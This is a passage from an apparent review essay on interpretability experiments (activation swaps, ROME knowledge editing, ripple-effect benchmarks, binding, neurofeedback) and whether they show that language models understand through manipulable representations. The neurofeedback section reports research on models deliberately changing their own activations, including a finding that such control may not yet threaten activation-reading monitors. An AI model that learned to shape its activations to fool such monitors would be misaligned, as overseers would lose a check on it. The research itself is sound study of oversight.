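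Requiring maps to be linear doesn't prevent every wrong answer. The subspace illusion occurs with linear swaps, and Sutter and colleagues' linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. A linear map can also fail even when the model uses the variable, because the model may encode it in another way. The failure on new names suggests a more useful requirement than linearity: a map should work on names and sentence patterns it wasn't trained on. But the illusion persisted when Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names and sentence patterns, so this requirement isn't sufficient either.

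### When the rest of the network compensates

Interventions can also make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the contribution of one attention layer at a time and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups.

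Suppose one component adds 2 to the model's preference for "are" over "is". A backup normally adds nothing but adds 1.5 when the first component is missing. Removing the first component then lowers the preference by only 0.5, a quarter of what the component contributes. Removing the backup alone has no effect. A researcher would see the full drop of 2 only by removing both.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that when researchers remove single attention heads, the model compensates only partly, and the amount varies between prompts. Compensation therefore explains a smaller effect than expected better than it explains no effect across many prompts.

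An experiment can also miss a representation because several components share it. Wu and colleagues found that the combined attention output of one layer in GPT-2 gave an interchange accuracy of about 48% for name position. When they ran DAS on that layer's attention heads one at a time, every head scored 0%. Even the two most important heads together scored less than 20%.

Some compensation happens without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running vector, over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the cosine between the two additions averaged about −0.2. If the additions have the same length, each layer cancels about a fifth of what the previous layer wrote. The pattern is absent at the start of training and develops gradually.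 Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones.

In further experiments, Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer makes a larger correction when the previous layer's contribution is larger. The layer cancels some directions completely and strengthens a few others. An edit to one layer's output may therefore have little effect because the next layer removes it, even if the model normally uses information in that direction. They think this helps explain why steering often requires very large edits. If so, an edit large enough to survive may push the activation outside its normal range.

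### Locating a fact and changing it

Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores a fact by editing that place and showing that the model's answer changes. Meng and colleagues, for example, used interventions to locate facts in GPT models and then changed them with a method called ROME. It alters the matrix $W$ that produces the output of one feed-forward network:

$$W' = W + \mathbf{a}\,\mathbf{b}^\top.$$

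For hidden values $x$, the edit adds $(\mathbf{b} \cdot x)\,\mathbf{a}$ to the output. To make the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, ROME sets $\mathbf{b}$ so that $\mathbf{b} \cdot x$ is large when the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, and $\mathbf{a}$ so that the addition causes later layers to produce "Rome".

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues examined the connection between locating a fact in a model and editing it. They argue that a successful edit doesn't show that the chosen location is necessary or best for the edit, or that editing works better where the evidence for storage is stronger. Makelov and colleagues report that Hase's team found the editing method ROME could change a fact even in layers where the fact didn't seem to be stored.

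The formula makes this less surprising. For the edit to work, the hidden values must distinguish the Eiffel Tower from other subjects, and later layers must respond to $\mathbf{a}$. Many layers could meet both conditions without storing the tower's location, so a successful edit at one layer doesn't show that the location is stored there.

Makelov and colleagues connect this to the subspace illusion. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely approximated ROME's edits by changing the hidden values along a single direction. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, with 1 meaning the model became certain of it. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, every score fell below 0.001. ROME can therefore work by activating a path that the model doesn't normally use. This makes a successful edit poor evidence about where the original fact was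 stored, though it isn't a fault in an editing method, whose purpose is to change the model.

### Checks and what they leave open

Each of these errors has at least one useful check:

| Possible error | Check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The swap activates a dormant direction | Swap the whole component, and repeat the swap without the disconnected part | Two real signals that cancel would give similar results |
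| The edited activation is outside the normal range | Compare it with activations from real inputs that have the intended property | Distance alone doesn't show whether the difference matters |
| The alignment map solves the task itself | Repeat the search on a model with random weights, and test on new kinds of input | Nobody knows how complex a map should be allowed to be |
| Other components compensate or share the work | Edit several components or successive layers together | There may be backups that nobody has found |
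| An edit works where the information isn't stored | Try the same edit in other layers | The information may not have a single location |

The checks work best in combination. The direction in GPT-2's running vector, for instance, kept its effect after its disconnected part was removed, and it worked on new names and sentence patterns. It was also similar (cosine 0.78) to the direction Makelov and colleagues calculated from the attention heads that copy the name.

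No finite set of tests can rule out a hidden effect on untested inputs. Several explanations may also fit all the tests, as Joshi and colleagues point out. For example, if tone and topic change together in every available text, experiments with those texts can't establish whether a direction represents tone or topic. Texts in which the two vary separately might help, but more edits of the same kind won't.

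Joshi and colleagues also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. A researcher can rerun a prompt with any edit and see what the model does, but she can't tell from the output whether the edited activation is the one the model would have had if only the named property had been different. For grammatical number, she can compare the edited activation with the one for a real input, "The key to the cabinet". For a property such as whether the model believes a statement, nobody has pairs of inputs known to differ only in that respect.

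## Whether an edit changes everything that should follow from it

An edit can pass all these checks and still change only one answer. Suppose a researcher edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit may work as a lever, which moves one output. The model then answers "Rome" when someone asks for the tower's city, but still recommends the tower to people planning a trip to France. Or the edit may have changed manipulable structure, in which case the other answers that depend on the tower's location change too. (Beckmann and Queloz's "causal lever" is a broader term that covers both cases.)

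Under URM, Wilkenfeld's definition of understanding, having the modified representation must let the thinker make effective inferences about the object, so an edit that changes only one answer is not enough. Suppose a person's mental map puts a bridge on the wrong street. If she learned to name the right street but kept planning routes over the wrong one, she would have memorised a correction without changing her map. How good her inferences must be depends on the context, so she needn't update everything, but repeating an answer that somebody else supplied isn't an inference.

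### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

If the edit changes what the model represents about the tower's location, its answers should change like this:

| Question about the tower | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Paris | Rome | This is the edit itself |
| Country | France | Italy | Rome is in Italy |
| Local language | French | Italian | People in Rome speak Italian |
| Local currency | euro | euro | Italy also uses the euro |
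| Height | 330 metres | 330 metres | Height doesn't depend on location |

The tower's height stays the same because it doesn't depend on the city, while the currency stays the same because Paris and Rome both use the euro. A correct "euro" can't show whether the model worked out the consequences of the move or ignored them. To find out, the experimenter would have to move the tower to a city with a different currency, such as Tokyo, and see whether the answer becomes "yen". A wrong currency after the move to Rome would still be a sign of damage.

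It isn't always clear what should follow from an edit, such as one that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If somebody moved the tower there last year, Gustave Eiffel's company still built it for the Paris exhibition of 1889, but if it has always stood in Rome, it's unclear who built it. An experimenter has to decide which consequences to count before running the test.

### What happens after a change to the weights

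Most tests of this kind come from research on knowledge editing, which tries to update facts in a model without retraining it. Knowledge editing methods usually change the model's weights, which affects every later input, whereas an edit to an activation lasts for one run.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a set of 4,000 edits from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Half were recent additions to the database, and half were false facts about random or popular subjects. Each edit came with about 19 to 27 test questions, which they sorted by how the answer depends on the edited fact. The table applies five of their six criteria to the tower and gives the accuracy of ROME, the weight-editing method of Meng and colleagues, in GPT-2 XL:

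| What the question tests | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | 26.5% |
| Combining the new fact with facts about Rome | Who is the mayor of the city where the Eiffel Tower stands? | 37.9% |
| Reaching the tower through another fact | In which city is Gustave Eiffel's most famous tower? | 37.7% |
| Another name for the subject | Which city is La Tour Eiffel in? | at least 86.8% |
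| Facts that should stay the same | How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | 37.6% |

(The figure for other names is the minimum over all the models and methods they tried. The sixth criterion checks that adding an item to a list, such as a new sibling, doesn't erase the others.)

The last row is the most surprising because Cohen and colleagues used only questions that the model could answer before the edit, so an edit that did nothing would have scored about 100% there. ROME therefore damaged old facts as well as failing to spread the new one. Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 of ROME's failures in GPT-2. The model gave its original answer in only 27% of them, avoided answering in 31%, and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in 42%.

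ROME's formula suggests one reason. The edit adds a vector that depends on the network's hidden values at the tower's name. These values are probably similar whether the text is about the tower's city or its height, so the edit adds a similar vector in both cases. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) gives a related explanation: side effects come mainly from correlations between facts in the model's activation space. On that view, an edit spreads to facts the model encodes similarly, which may not be the facts that follow from the edit.

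Popular subjects were especially hard. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ROME got 53.8% of logical consequences right for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on a popular subject.

### Knowing the facts without combining them

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains of facts in *MQuAKE*. In one example, they edited a model to name James Watt as the creator of the film *WALL-E* and Beijing as the headquarters of the University of Glasgow. They then asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The answer should change from Emeryville, the home of Pixar, to Beijing. To answer correctly, the model has to combine both edits with a fact it had already learned, that Watt worked for the university.

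They ran 3,000 such cases on GPT-J with four ways of changing the weights. MEND uses a second network to compute the changes, and MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. In the last column, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering:

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chains answered | Chains answered with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Further training on the new facts | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
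| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Before the edits, GPT-J could recall every separate fact but answered only 40.5% of the chains, so about 40% is a fairer target for the edited models than 100%. They still fell far short of it. Writing out the steps more than doubled ROME's score, probably because it turns a chain into a series of direct questions, which ROME-edited models answer well.

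The position of the edited fact in the chain could also matter. ROME's edit responds to the subject's name. A question about "Gustave Eiffel's most famous tower" doesn't name the Eiffel Tower, and if the model identifies the tower only after the edited layer, the edit comes too early to affect the answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because in GPT-2 ROME did equally well on questions with and without the name. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests the two positions separately in GPT-J, with 240 questions that need the edited fact first and 359 that need it second, and varies which layers are edited.

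### A bad edit or a missing structure?

Cohen and colleagues' comparison method is good evidence against concluding from these results that language models store facts as isolated sentences. They left the weights alone and began the prompt with the new fact, in the form "Imagine that ...". This beat ROME by 29 percentage points in a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and by more than 10 points in the larger GPT-NeoX. In GPT-3, where they couldn't change the weights, it averaged between 78% and 90%.

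LLaMA could therefore work out many consequences of a fact given in the prompt, but missed them when ROME wrote the same fact into its weights. The failure must come at least partly from the edit. ROME can also change a fact in layers that don't seem to store it, as Hase's team found, so its failures are weak evidence about how the model organises what it knows. Success with the prompt shows only that the model can reason from a sentence it is given, which may not involve changing the stored fact.

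A high score wouldn't necessarily show that the model connects a fact to its consequences either. Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, keeps the new facts in a list outside the model, breaks each question into steps and checks each answer against the list. It did much better than the weight edits, but it relies heavily on this external procedure. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) addresses the same problem and cites ChainEdit, a method that spreads an edit through chains of logical rules. That may be a good way to keep a model up to date, but if the editor works out the consequences and writes them in, their presence afterwards isn't evidence that the model connects them.

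### Changing one attribute of a city

Edits to activations are a better test of structure, because the experimenter can take the new value from the model's own processing of another input. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used such swaps in *RAVEL* to test whether they could change one attribute of an entity in Llama 2 7B without changing the others. For cities, the attributes were country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

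For example, they run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace part of the activation at "Paris" with the matching part from a sentence about Tokyo. If that part encodes the continent, the model should answer "Asia". If it encodes nothing else, the same swap should leave "French" as the answer to "People in Paris speak". Cause is the share of swaps that change the target attribute correctly, Iso is the share of answers about other attributes that stay the same, and the overall score is their average:

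$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

An edit that did nothing would score 0% on Cause and 100% on Iso, or 50% overall. The best method, a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) trained on both goals, scored 60.1% on new cities and other entities and 65.6% on new prompts. Ordinary DAS scored about 57% on both, and a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6% and 46.8%, slightly worse than doing nothing.

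Isolating an attribute can conflict with getting the consequences of an edit right. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, so an edit to its country should also change its continent. RAVEL counts that change as an error. The improved DAS mostly learned to avoid such changes, so an edited Llama 2 may place Paris in both Japan and Europe. This suggests that the model can use the activation at "Paris" to retrieve each attribute separately, without inferring the continent from the country.

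Ordinary DAS did change the continent, but that isn't good evidence of inference either. It changed the continent and the time zone whichever attribute it targeted, even latitude, which doesn't determine a city's time zone. None of the five supervised methods could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. If the model inferred a city's language from its country, that would explain why those two change together. But nobody can infer a city's latitude from its longitude, so attributes can also change together just because the model encodes them together. An asymmetry would be better evidence, since a city's country determines its continent but not the other way around.

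### Swapping who lives where

Some edits to activations also change what should follow from them. In Othello-GPT, changing a disc on the represented board changed the whole set of moves the model treated as legal. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found a similar effect in ordinary language models. In one prompt, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model must say which city Bob lives in. To answer, it has to track which person goes with which country, a task psychologists call binding.

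Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model labels each pair by adding a vector to both members. If $f_E$ and $f_A$ stand for the content of a person and a country, the activations for person $e$ and country $a$ in pair $k$ are

$$f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's label. They estimated the difference between the two country labels, $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$, from 500 samples. Adding it to the activation for "France" and subtracting it from the one for "Thailand" should give Bob's label to France and Alice's to Thailand. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B still answered according to the original sentences:

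| Edit | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's labels | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

In the last row, the second edit cancels the first, as it should if the vectors are labels. This rules out most explanations based on damage, because two harmful edits should be worse than one. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

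The edit also changed an answer the model had to infer. The prompt names countries and the question asks for a city, so after the swap the model had to go from Bob to France and then to Paris. The labels weren't specific to one task, either. In prompts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.71 with labels from a task about coloured shapes, 0.80 with labels from one about fruit, and only 0.47 with labels from one about biographies, compared with 0.88 for the original task's labels and 0.33 for guessing.

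They found this mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested, but they also describe a question-answering task where the model uses a different mechanism. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that part of the label encodes order, so editing whether something came first or second changes what the model binds it to.

### An answer that appears in neither run

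Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied stories in which two characters each fill a container without seeing what the other does. In one example, the first character pours beer and the second pours coffee. When asked what the second character believes her container holds, Llama 3 70B correctly answers "coffee". They also ran the model on a version with the characters in the opposite order and different drinks, for which the answer was "tea". They then copied the activation at the final token from the "tea" run into the "coffee" run.

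When they copied it from layers after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases of this kind. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the answer was the equivalent of "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Prakash and colleagues explain that in these layers the model holds a pointer meaning roughly "the first drink in the story", and doesn't yet hold the drink's name. The first drink was tea in the second story but beer in the original.

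This is very good evidence that the model uses the edited content in a further computation. The copied activation came from a story with different drinks, so it couldn't have directly made the word "beer" more likely. The model must have combined the new pointer with the rest of the original story.

It is weaker evidence about beliefs, because what a character believes about her own container in these stories is true, so the model can answer by tracking who poured what. Prakash and colleagues also studied stories in which one character can watch the other. They report that in those stories the model uses another label, for who can see whom, to update the watching character's beliefs.

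### One edit, several questions

Each of these experiments tested an edit on a single kind of question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, tests the same edit on several kinds. Its title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for reasoning and speech when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. A representation that many later computations can read is close to what manipulable structure requires.

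The researchers computed a direction for every token in the vocabulary of Anthropic's Claude models. At layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change in the activation affects the last layer at that position and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

The matrix $W_U$ turns the last layer's vector into word scores. The row of $W_U J_\ell$ for "France" is the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce "France" at some point. The edit replaced France with China by measuring the amounts of the France and China directions in the activation and exchanging them. It left everything at right angles to both directions unchanged.

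They made this swap in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the answers for China. They then tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The correct answer for the new word became the model's top choice in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the size of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, and they tended to fail when the activation contained little of the original word's direction. The researchers think that some concepts may not line up with the direction for any single token.

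Manipulable structure would require one swap to change all four answers in its category, and the total of 76 doesn't show how often that happened. The test is also easier than moving the Eiffel Tower, because replacing France with China throughout a prompt is rather like changing the question, while moving the tower should change some facts about it and preserve others.

Another experiment avoids the first of these similarities, because the edited concept never appears in the prompt. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. When the researchers swapped the model's direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the right new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The direction for "spider" might have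 contained some of the answer "8", so the researchers also tried swapping the answers directly. Those swaps took effect later in the network, which suggests that the model used its representation of the animal to compute the number.

### Where the consequences stop

The same study found that an edit can change only some of the behavior that should follow from it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped its representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". The model then named French as the language of the passage. It also named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language, and the franc instead of the peseta when asked for the old currency. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. The results were similar across eight passages.

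Line lengths gave a similar result. When the model was asked how many characters a line contained, swapping its representation of a length in the forties for one in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its own lines, although the model needs to track their length to do that.

The model seems to have at least two representations of the language, one for answering questions and another for writing. This resembles the two-coordinate example with a second copy of grammatical number, where editing one copy changed the verb but not the pronoun. Whether the edited representation of "Spanish" counts as manipulable structure depends on which tasks are supposed to use it. The edit fails if those tasks include continuing the text, but succeeds almost every time if they include only answering questions about the language.

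If a researcher counts only the tasks that an edit changes, every edit will pass the test. She needs a separate reason to expect a task to depend on the edited content. For example, if an edit is meant to make a model treat a Spanish passage as French, she can expect the model to continue it in French, because a writer who thought the text was in French would do so.

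## Whether the experimenter's edits show an ability of the model

When Anthropic's researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside Claude, the model gave the right number of legs for an ant. But URM requires that the thinker be able to modify the representation, and here the researchers modified it. Someone who accepts URM can therefore agree that the edit worked and still ask whether Claude could have made the change itself.

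### Changing a map by hand

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (Yiling Wu, 2026) describes two systems that store the same map of six places, as a table of which pairs have a passage between them. Both use the same search procedure to find the shortest route between any two places, including routes nobody has asked about before. They then receive reports about a different set of passages between the same places. One system writes a new table from the reports and the other keeps its old one, a difference that no question about the old map could have revealed.

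Let $r$ be the stored table, $v(r, x)$ the answer a system gives to question $x$, and $U(r, d)$ the table it stores after receiving reports $d$. The two systems have the same $r$ and $v$ and differ only in $U$. For the system that keeps its old map, $U(r, d) = r$ whatever the reports contain. Answers about the old map depend only on $v$ and $r$, so they give no information about $U$.

The argument from Wu's example also applies when an experimenter edits the map, though nobody does so in the example itself. Suppose a researcher deletes one passage from the table in the system that never revises its map. The system now plans routes around the missing passage and correctly identifies any place that has become unreachable. The table passes every test for manipulable structure. Yet if somebody had only reported that the passage was closed, the system would have kept recommending it. An edit replaces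 $r$ by hand, so it tests $v$ but not $U$.

Even perfect edits therefore don't guarantee that a system can revise its own representations. As Wu makes clear, they also don't show that a language model lacks this ability. The same layers of a language model build and use its representations, so successful edits may still be some evidence that the model can revise them itself.

URM may not exclude the system with the old map. On Kelp's reading, using the representation in new cases may be enough to satisfy URM, and this system plans routes it has never planned before. Wu notes that a new route is in one sense a new representation. On this generous reading, a model that draws new conclusions from an edited representation also satisfies URM. A stricter reading, which fits Wilkenfeld's wording better, requires the thinker to be able to change how the representation depicts the object, and planning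 a route doesn't do that.

### When new text changes a representation

One could reply that language models, unlike the system that keeps its old map, update their representations whenever new text arrives. Beckmann and Queloz make this point about Othello-GPT, which adjusts its representation of the board after every move without changing its weights.

This reply is largely right, but the word "update" may be misleading. Beckmann and Queloz explain that attention at a given layer can read only what earlier positions had computed by the same depth. Othello-GPT needs several layers to work out the board. When the next move arrives, the early layers can't read the finished board from the move before, so the model probably has to work much of it out again from the list of moves instead of just changing the previous board.

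Such a person seems to understand the position, since she always ends up with the right board. A more serious limit is that Othello-GPT can respond only to moves. Its vocabulary can't express that a disc was placed by mistake and should be removed. Li and colleagues had to edit the activations to give it boards that no legal game can produce. In Wu's notation, $v$ works on boards that $U$ can never reach.

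A prompt to an ordinary language model can describe almost any change. When Cohen and colleagues introduced a new fact with "Imagine that ...", models worked out many of its consequences that they missed when the fact was edited into their weights. The researchers supplied the fact, but the models made whatever internal changes followed. Similarly, if someone reads that a bridge has closed and corrects her mental map, we'd still say that she made the correction. But Cohen and colleagues recorded only the models' answers, so the experiment doesn't show which representations changed.

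Park and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, measured a change of this kind inside the model. They assigned familiar words to the points of a graph, such as a ring, without regard to the words' meanings. They then gave the model a list of words generated by a random walk between neighbouring points. To predict a valid next word, the model has to infer which words are neighbours. As the list grew, the activations for the words suddenly rearranged to match the graph.

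Park and colleagues tracked this with the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words:

$$E = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2.$$

Suppose the activations for four words lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. If the ring follows the sides of the square, the energy is $E = 4$. If two of the ring's four links are diagonals, $E = 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6$. The energy falls as neighbours on the graph move closer together, but it would also fall to zero if all the activations became identical, so a low value needs support from another measure. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) adds a distance correlation, which should rise as distances between activations get closer to matching distances on the graph.

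When the words already had an order, as the days of the week do, the graph's structure still appeared but couldn't dominate the order learned in training. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* reports that models often can't use their new representations flexibly, even after learning them. This matters for URM, which requires that the modified representation help the thinker draw conclusions.

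Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, combined this kind of experiment with interventions. They gave models walks that mixed two graphs, and found both graphs in the activations at once, in separate subspaces. When they copied in late-layer activations from another run, almost all of that run's preference for one graph transferred. Steering along the difference between the graphs moved predictions in the intended direction, while control vectors of the same length did not. They conclude that the model infers the structure of the graph and also copies recent transitions.

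This design addresses URM better than an edit alone because the model built the representation from the text, and the researchers' edits then showed that the model's predictions depended on that representation. But the model only predicted the next word in a walk, so the experiment doesn't show that it could use the graph for anything else.

### Models told to change their own activations

A more direct test is to tell a model to change an internal state and then measure whether it does. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. When Lindsey told a model to "think about" a concept, or offered it an incentive to do so, the model's activations for that concept changed accordingly. Anthropic describes this as a degree of control that is still highly unreliable and limited in scope.

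Suppressing a concept seems harder for models than strengthening it. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) reports that models strengthened a concept's representation when asked to think about the concept. When asked not to think about it, they reduced the representation only to the level it has when nobody mentions the concept. Both requests name the concept, so the word alone can't explain the difference. The difference could come from text prediction rather than deliberate control. In ordinary text, a request to think about aquariums often comes before a passage about aquariums, so a model that predicts text may represent aquariums more strongly after such a request.

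In neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience, people see a reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*. They choose a direction in activation space and give the model example sentences, each labelled with the model's own score along that direction. They then ask the model to produce a particular score. They report that models can learn to do this from the examples alone, without any change to their weights, whereas human neurofeedback usually takes hours or days. They also report that models can control only part of what their activations encode.

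There is an easier way to succeed at this task if the model can choose its own words. Suppose the sentences with high scores are all cheerful. The model can then write a cheerful sentence, and its score will rise because it is processing cheerful text. Anyone who read the examples could do the same without access to the model's activations. To separate the two explanations, write the score as

$$s = t + c,$$

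where $t$ is the part due to the sentence and $c$ is any part the model adds by controlling its state. If the model writes one sentence when asked for a high score and another when asked for a low one, the difference between the scores is

$$s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}} = (t_{\text{high}} - t_{\text{low}}) + (c_{\text{high}} - c_{\text{low}}).$$

If the researcher makes it use the same sentence both times, the first bracket is zero and any difference must come from the second.

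*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) argues that the earlier experiments didn't rule out superficial explanations of this kind, because models might have succeeded without privileged access to their own states. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* then tested ten models. When the models could write freely, matching the pattern of the examples explained at least part of the apparent control. When the sentence was fixed, three of the ten still showed small but significant effects. This is the best evidence in the group that some models can change an activation on request, though the ability is weak. The paper concludes that such control may not yet threaten monitors that read activations, and that larger models might control their activations better.

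Even reliable control wouldn't satisfy URM on its own, because a model can strengthen its representation of aquariums on request without drawing any conclusion about them. The Anthropic study behind the spider experiment comes closer. It found that models can also adjust the representations they use for reasoning when told to, so the same kind of representation responds to instructions and affects later answers. In a stronger test, the experimenter would ask the model to replace one concept with another, without writing either down, and check whether its answers to several questions change.

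Several experiments test whether models can notice changes in their activations, which they might need to do to correct a mistake deliberately. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues added vectors for particular concepts to models' activations and asked the models whether anything had changed. The models detected a moderate share of these changes and never claimed to detect one that wasn't there. They did this best in their usual role as an assistant, which suggests that the ability comes largely from the later stages of training.

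*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can often classify their own internal states from labelled examples, and that editing a state changes the classification. It argues that a model relying on superficial patterns wouldn't respond to the edit. This doesn't seem to follow, because a model that was simply classifying the text would also do so from its activations, so an edit that changed how it represented the text could change its answer.

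### Testing understanding with questions

If the aim is to find out what a model can do, researchers could also just ask it to do things. *Does GPT Really Get It?*, by the computer scientists Mirabel Reid and Santosh Vempala, takes this approach. It applies URM to algorithms and defines five levels of understanding by the questions a person or model can answer. The examples here are about Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers by repeatedly dividing and keeping the remainder:

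| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Get the right answer in simple cases | Compute GCD(24, 15) |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Show each step | Compute GCD(462, 948) with working |
| 3. Representation | State the whole procedure | Write a program for it |
| 4. Exemplification or explanation | Find a case with a given property, or explain the algorithm to a particular audience | Which number below 55 takes the most steps with 55? |
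| 5. Extrapolation or counterfactual reasoning | Work out what happens if the input or the algorithm changes | If $x > y$, does GCD($2x$, $y$) always take more divisions than GCD($x$, $y$)? |

An ordinary script could meet the first three levels. Level 5 comes closest to URM, because the person has to vary the problem and see what follows. The answer to the example is no, because GCD(3, 2) takes two divisions and GCD(6, 2) takes one.

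Reid and Vempala surveyed 34 students about either this algorithm or a harder one, Ford–Fulkerson, which finds the maximum flow through a network. They left out students who said they didn't understand the algorithm or who answered fewer than half the questions. Among the remaining 23, scores fell steadily from the first question to the fifth, as the ordering of the levels predicts. The ten doctoral students did better than the 13 undergraduates on the last two questions, with no significant difference on the others.

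Reid and Vempala gave the same surveys, along with versions that used random numbers, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did about equally well and beat GPT-3.5 on every question. GPT-4 scored close to the doctoral students except on the fifth question, where the students did better. All three models were nearly perfect at writing code. Reid and Vempala warn that these results don't show that GPT-4 understood the algorithms better than undergraduates did, since the sample was small and the students may have been tired. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

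One failure bears directly on URM. Reid and Vempala asked for a network in which Ford–Fulkerson finds exactly six paths that each add to the flow. Six of the nine students who had this question drew six parallel paths, and the other three didn't try. None of the GPT models' networks worked, and every one that Reid and Vempala reviewed was too small. They suggest that GPT couldn't manipulate its representation of possible networks to find a shortcut. The answers alone don't establish this claim about the inside of the model, because GPT might have thought of parallel paths and then lost count while writing the list of connections.

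Correct answers can be just as hard to interpret. The answer to the Level 4 example is 34, because 34 and 55 are consecutive Fibonacci numbers, and such pairs make Euclid's algorithm take as long as possible. Many textbooks mention this, so a model could recall it instead of working out the answer. Reid and Vempala reply that their evaluation questions were almost certainly new because they used random numbers. But those questions test the lower levels, which a script could pass. The questions that matter most for URM came in only a few versions, and memory is a more serious worry there.

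A model's answers can show that it is able to imagine a change to a network, such as one closed link, and editing its activations could help show how it does so. A researcher could ask the model to imagine the change, record how its activations differ from those for the original network, and reverse that difference. If the model then answered as though the link were still open, the researcher would know that the model had made the change and that its answer depended on it.

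### Accounts that require less, or something else

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes an account on which a system can understand something without being able to modify its representation. It needs an internal model that tracks a property of the target without memorising the data, stable connections between that model and the target, and a way to use the model to make reliable predictions. As one check for memorisation, Freeborn suggests changing features of a situation $\omega$ that shouldn't matter to the property $p$ and seeing whether the prediction stays the same:

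$$\hat p(S, \omega) \approx \hat p(S, \pi(\omega)),$$

where $S$ is the system and $\pi$ is the irrelevant change. Wu's system with the old map would meet these conditions for as long as the map was accurate. Freeborn presents this as a deliberately thin notion of understanding and doesn't claim that it captures the ordinary concept.

Freeborn is stricter about what counts as the system's own ability. A procedure counts as part of the system only if it is fixed in advance and runs automatically in normal operation. This excludes probes that researchers train afterwards, and presumably researchers' edits too. If a product automatically steered its own language model, the steering could therefore count as the product's ability, but a one-off edit would be attributed to the researcher who made it.

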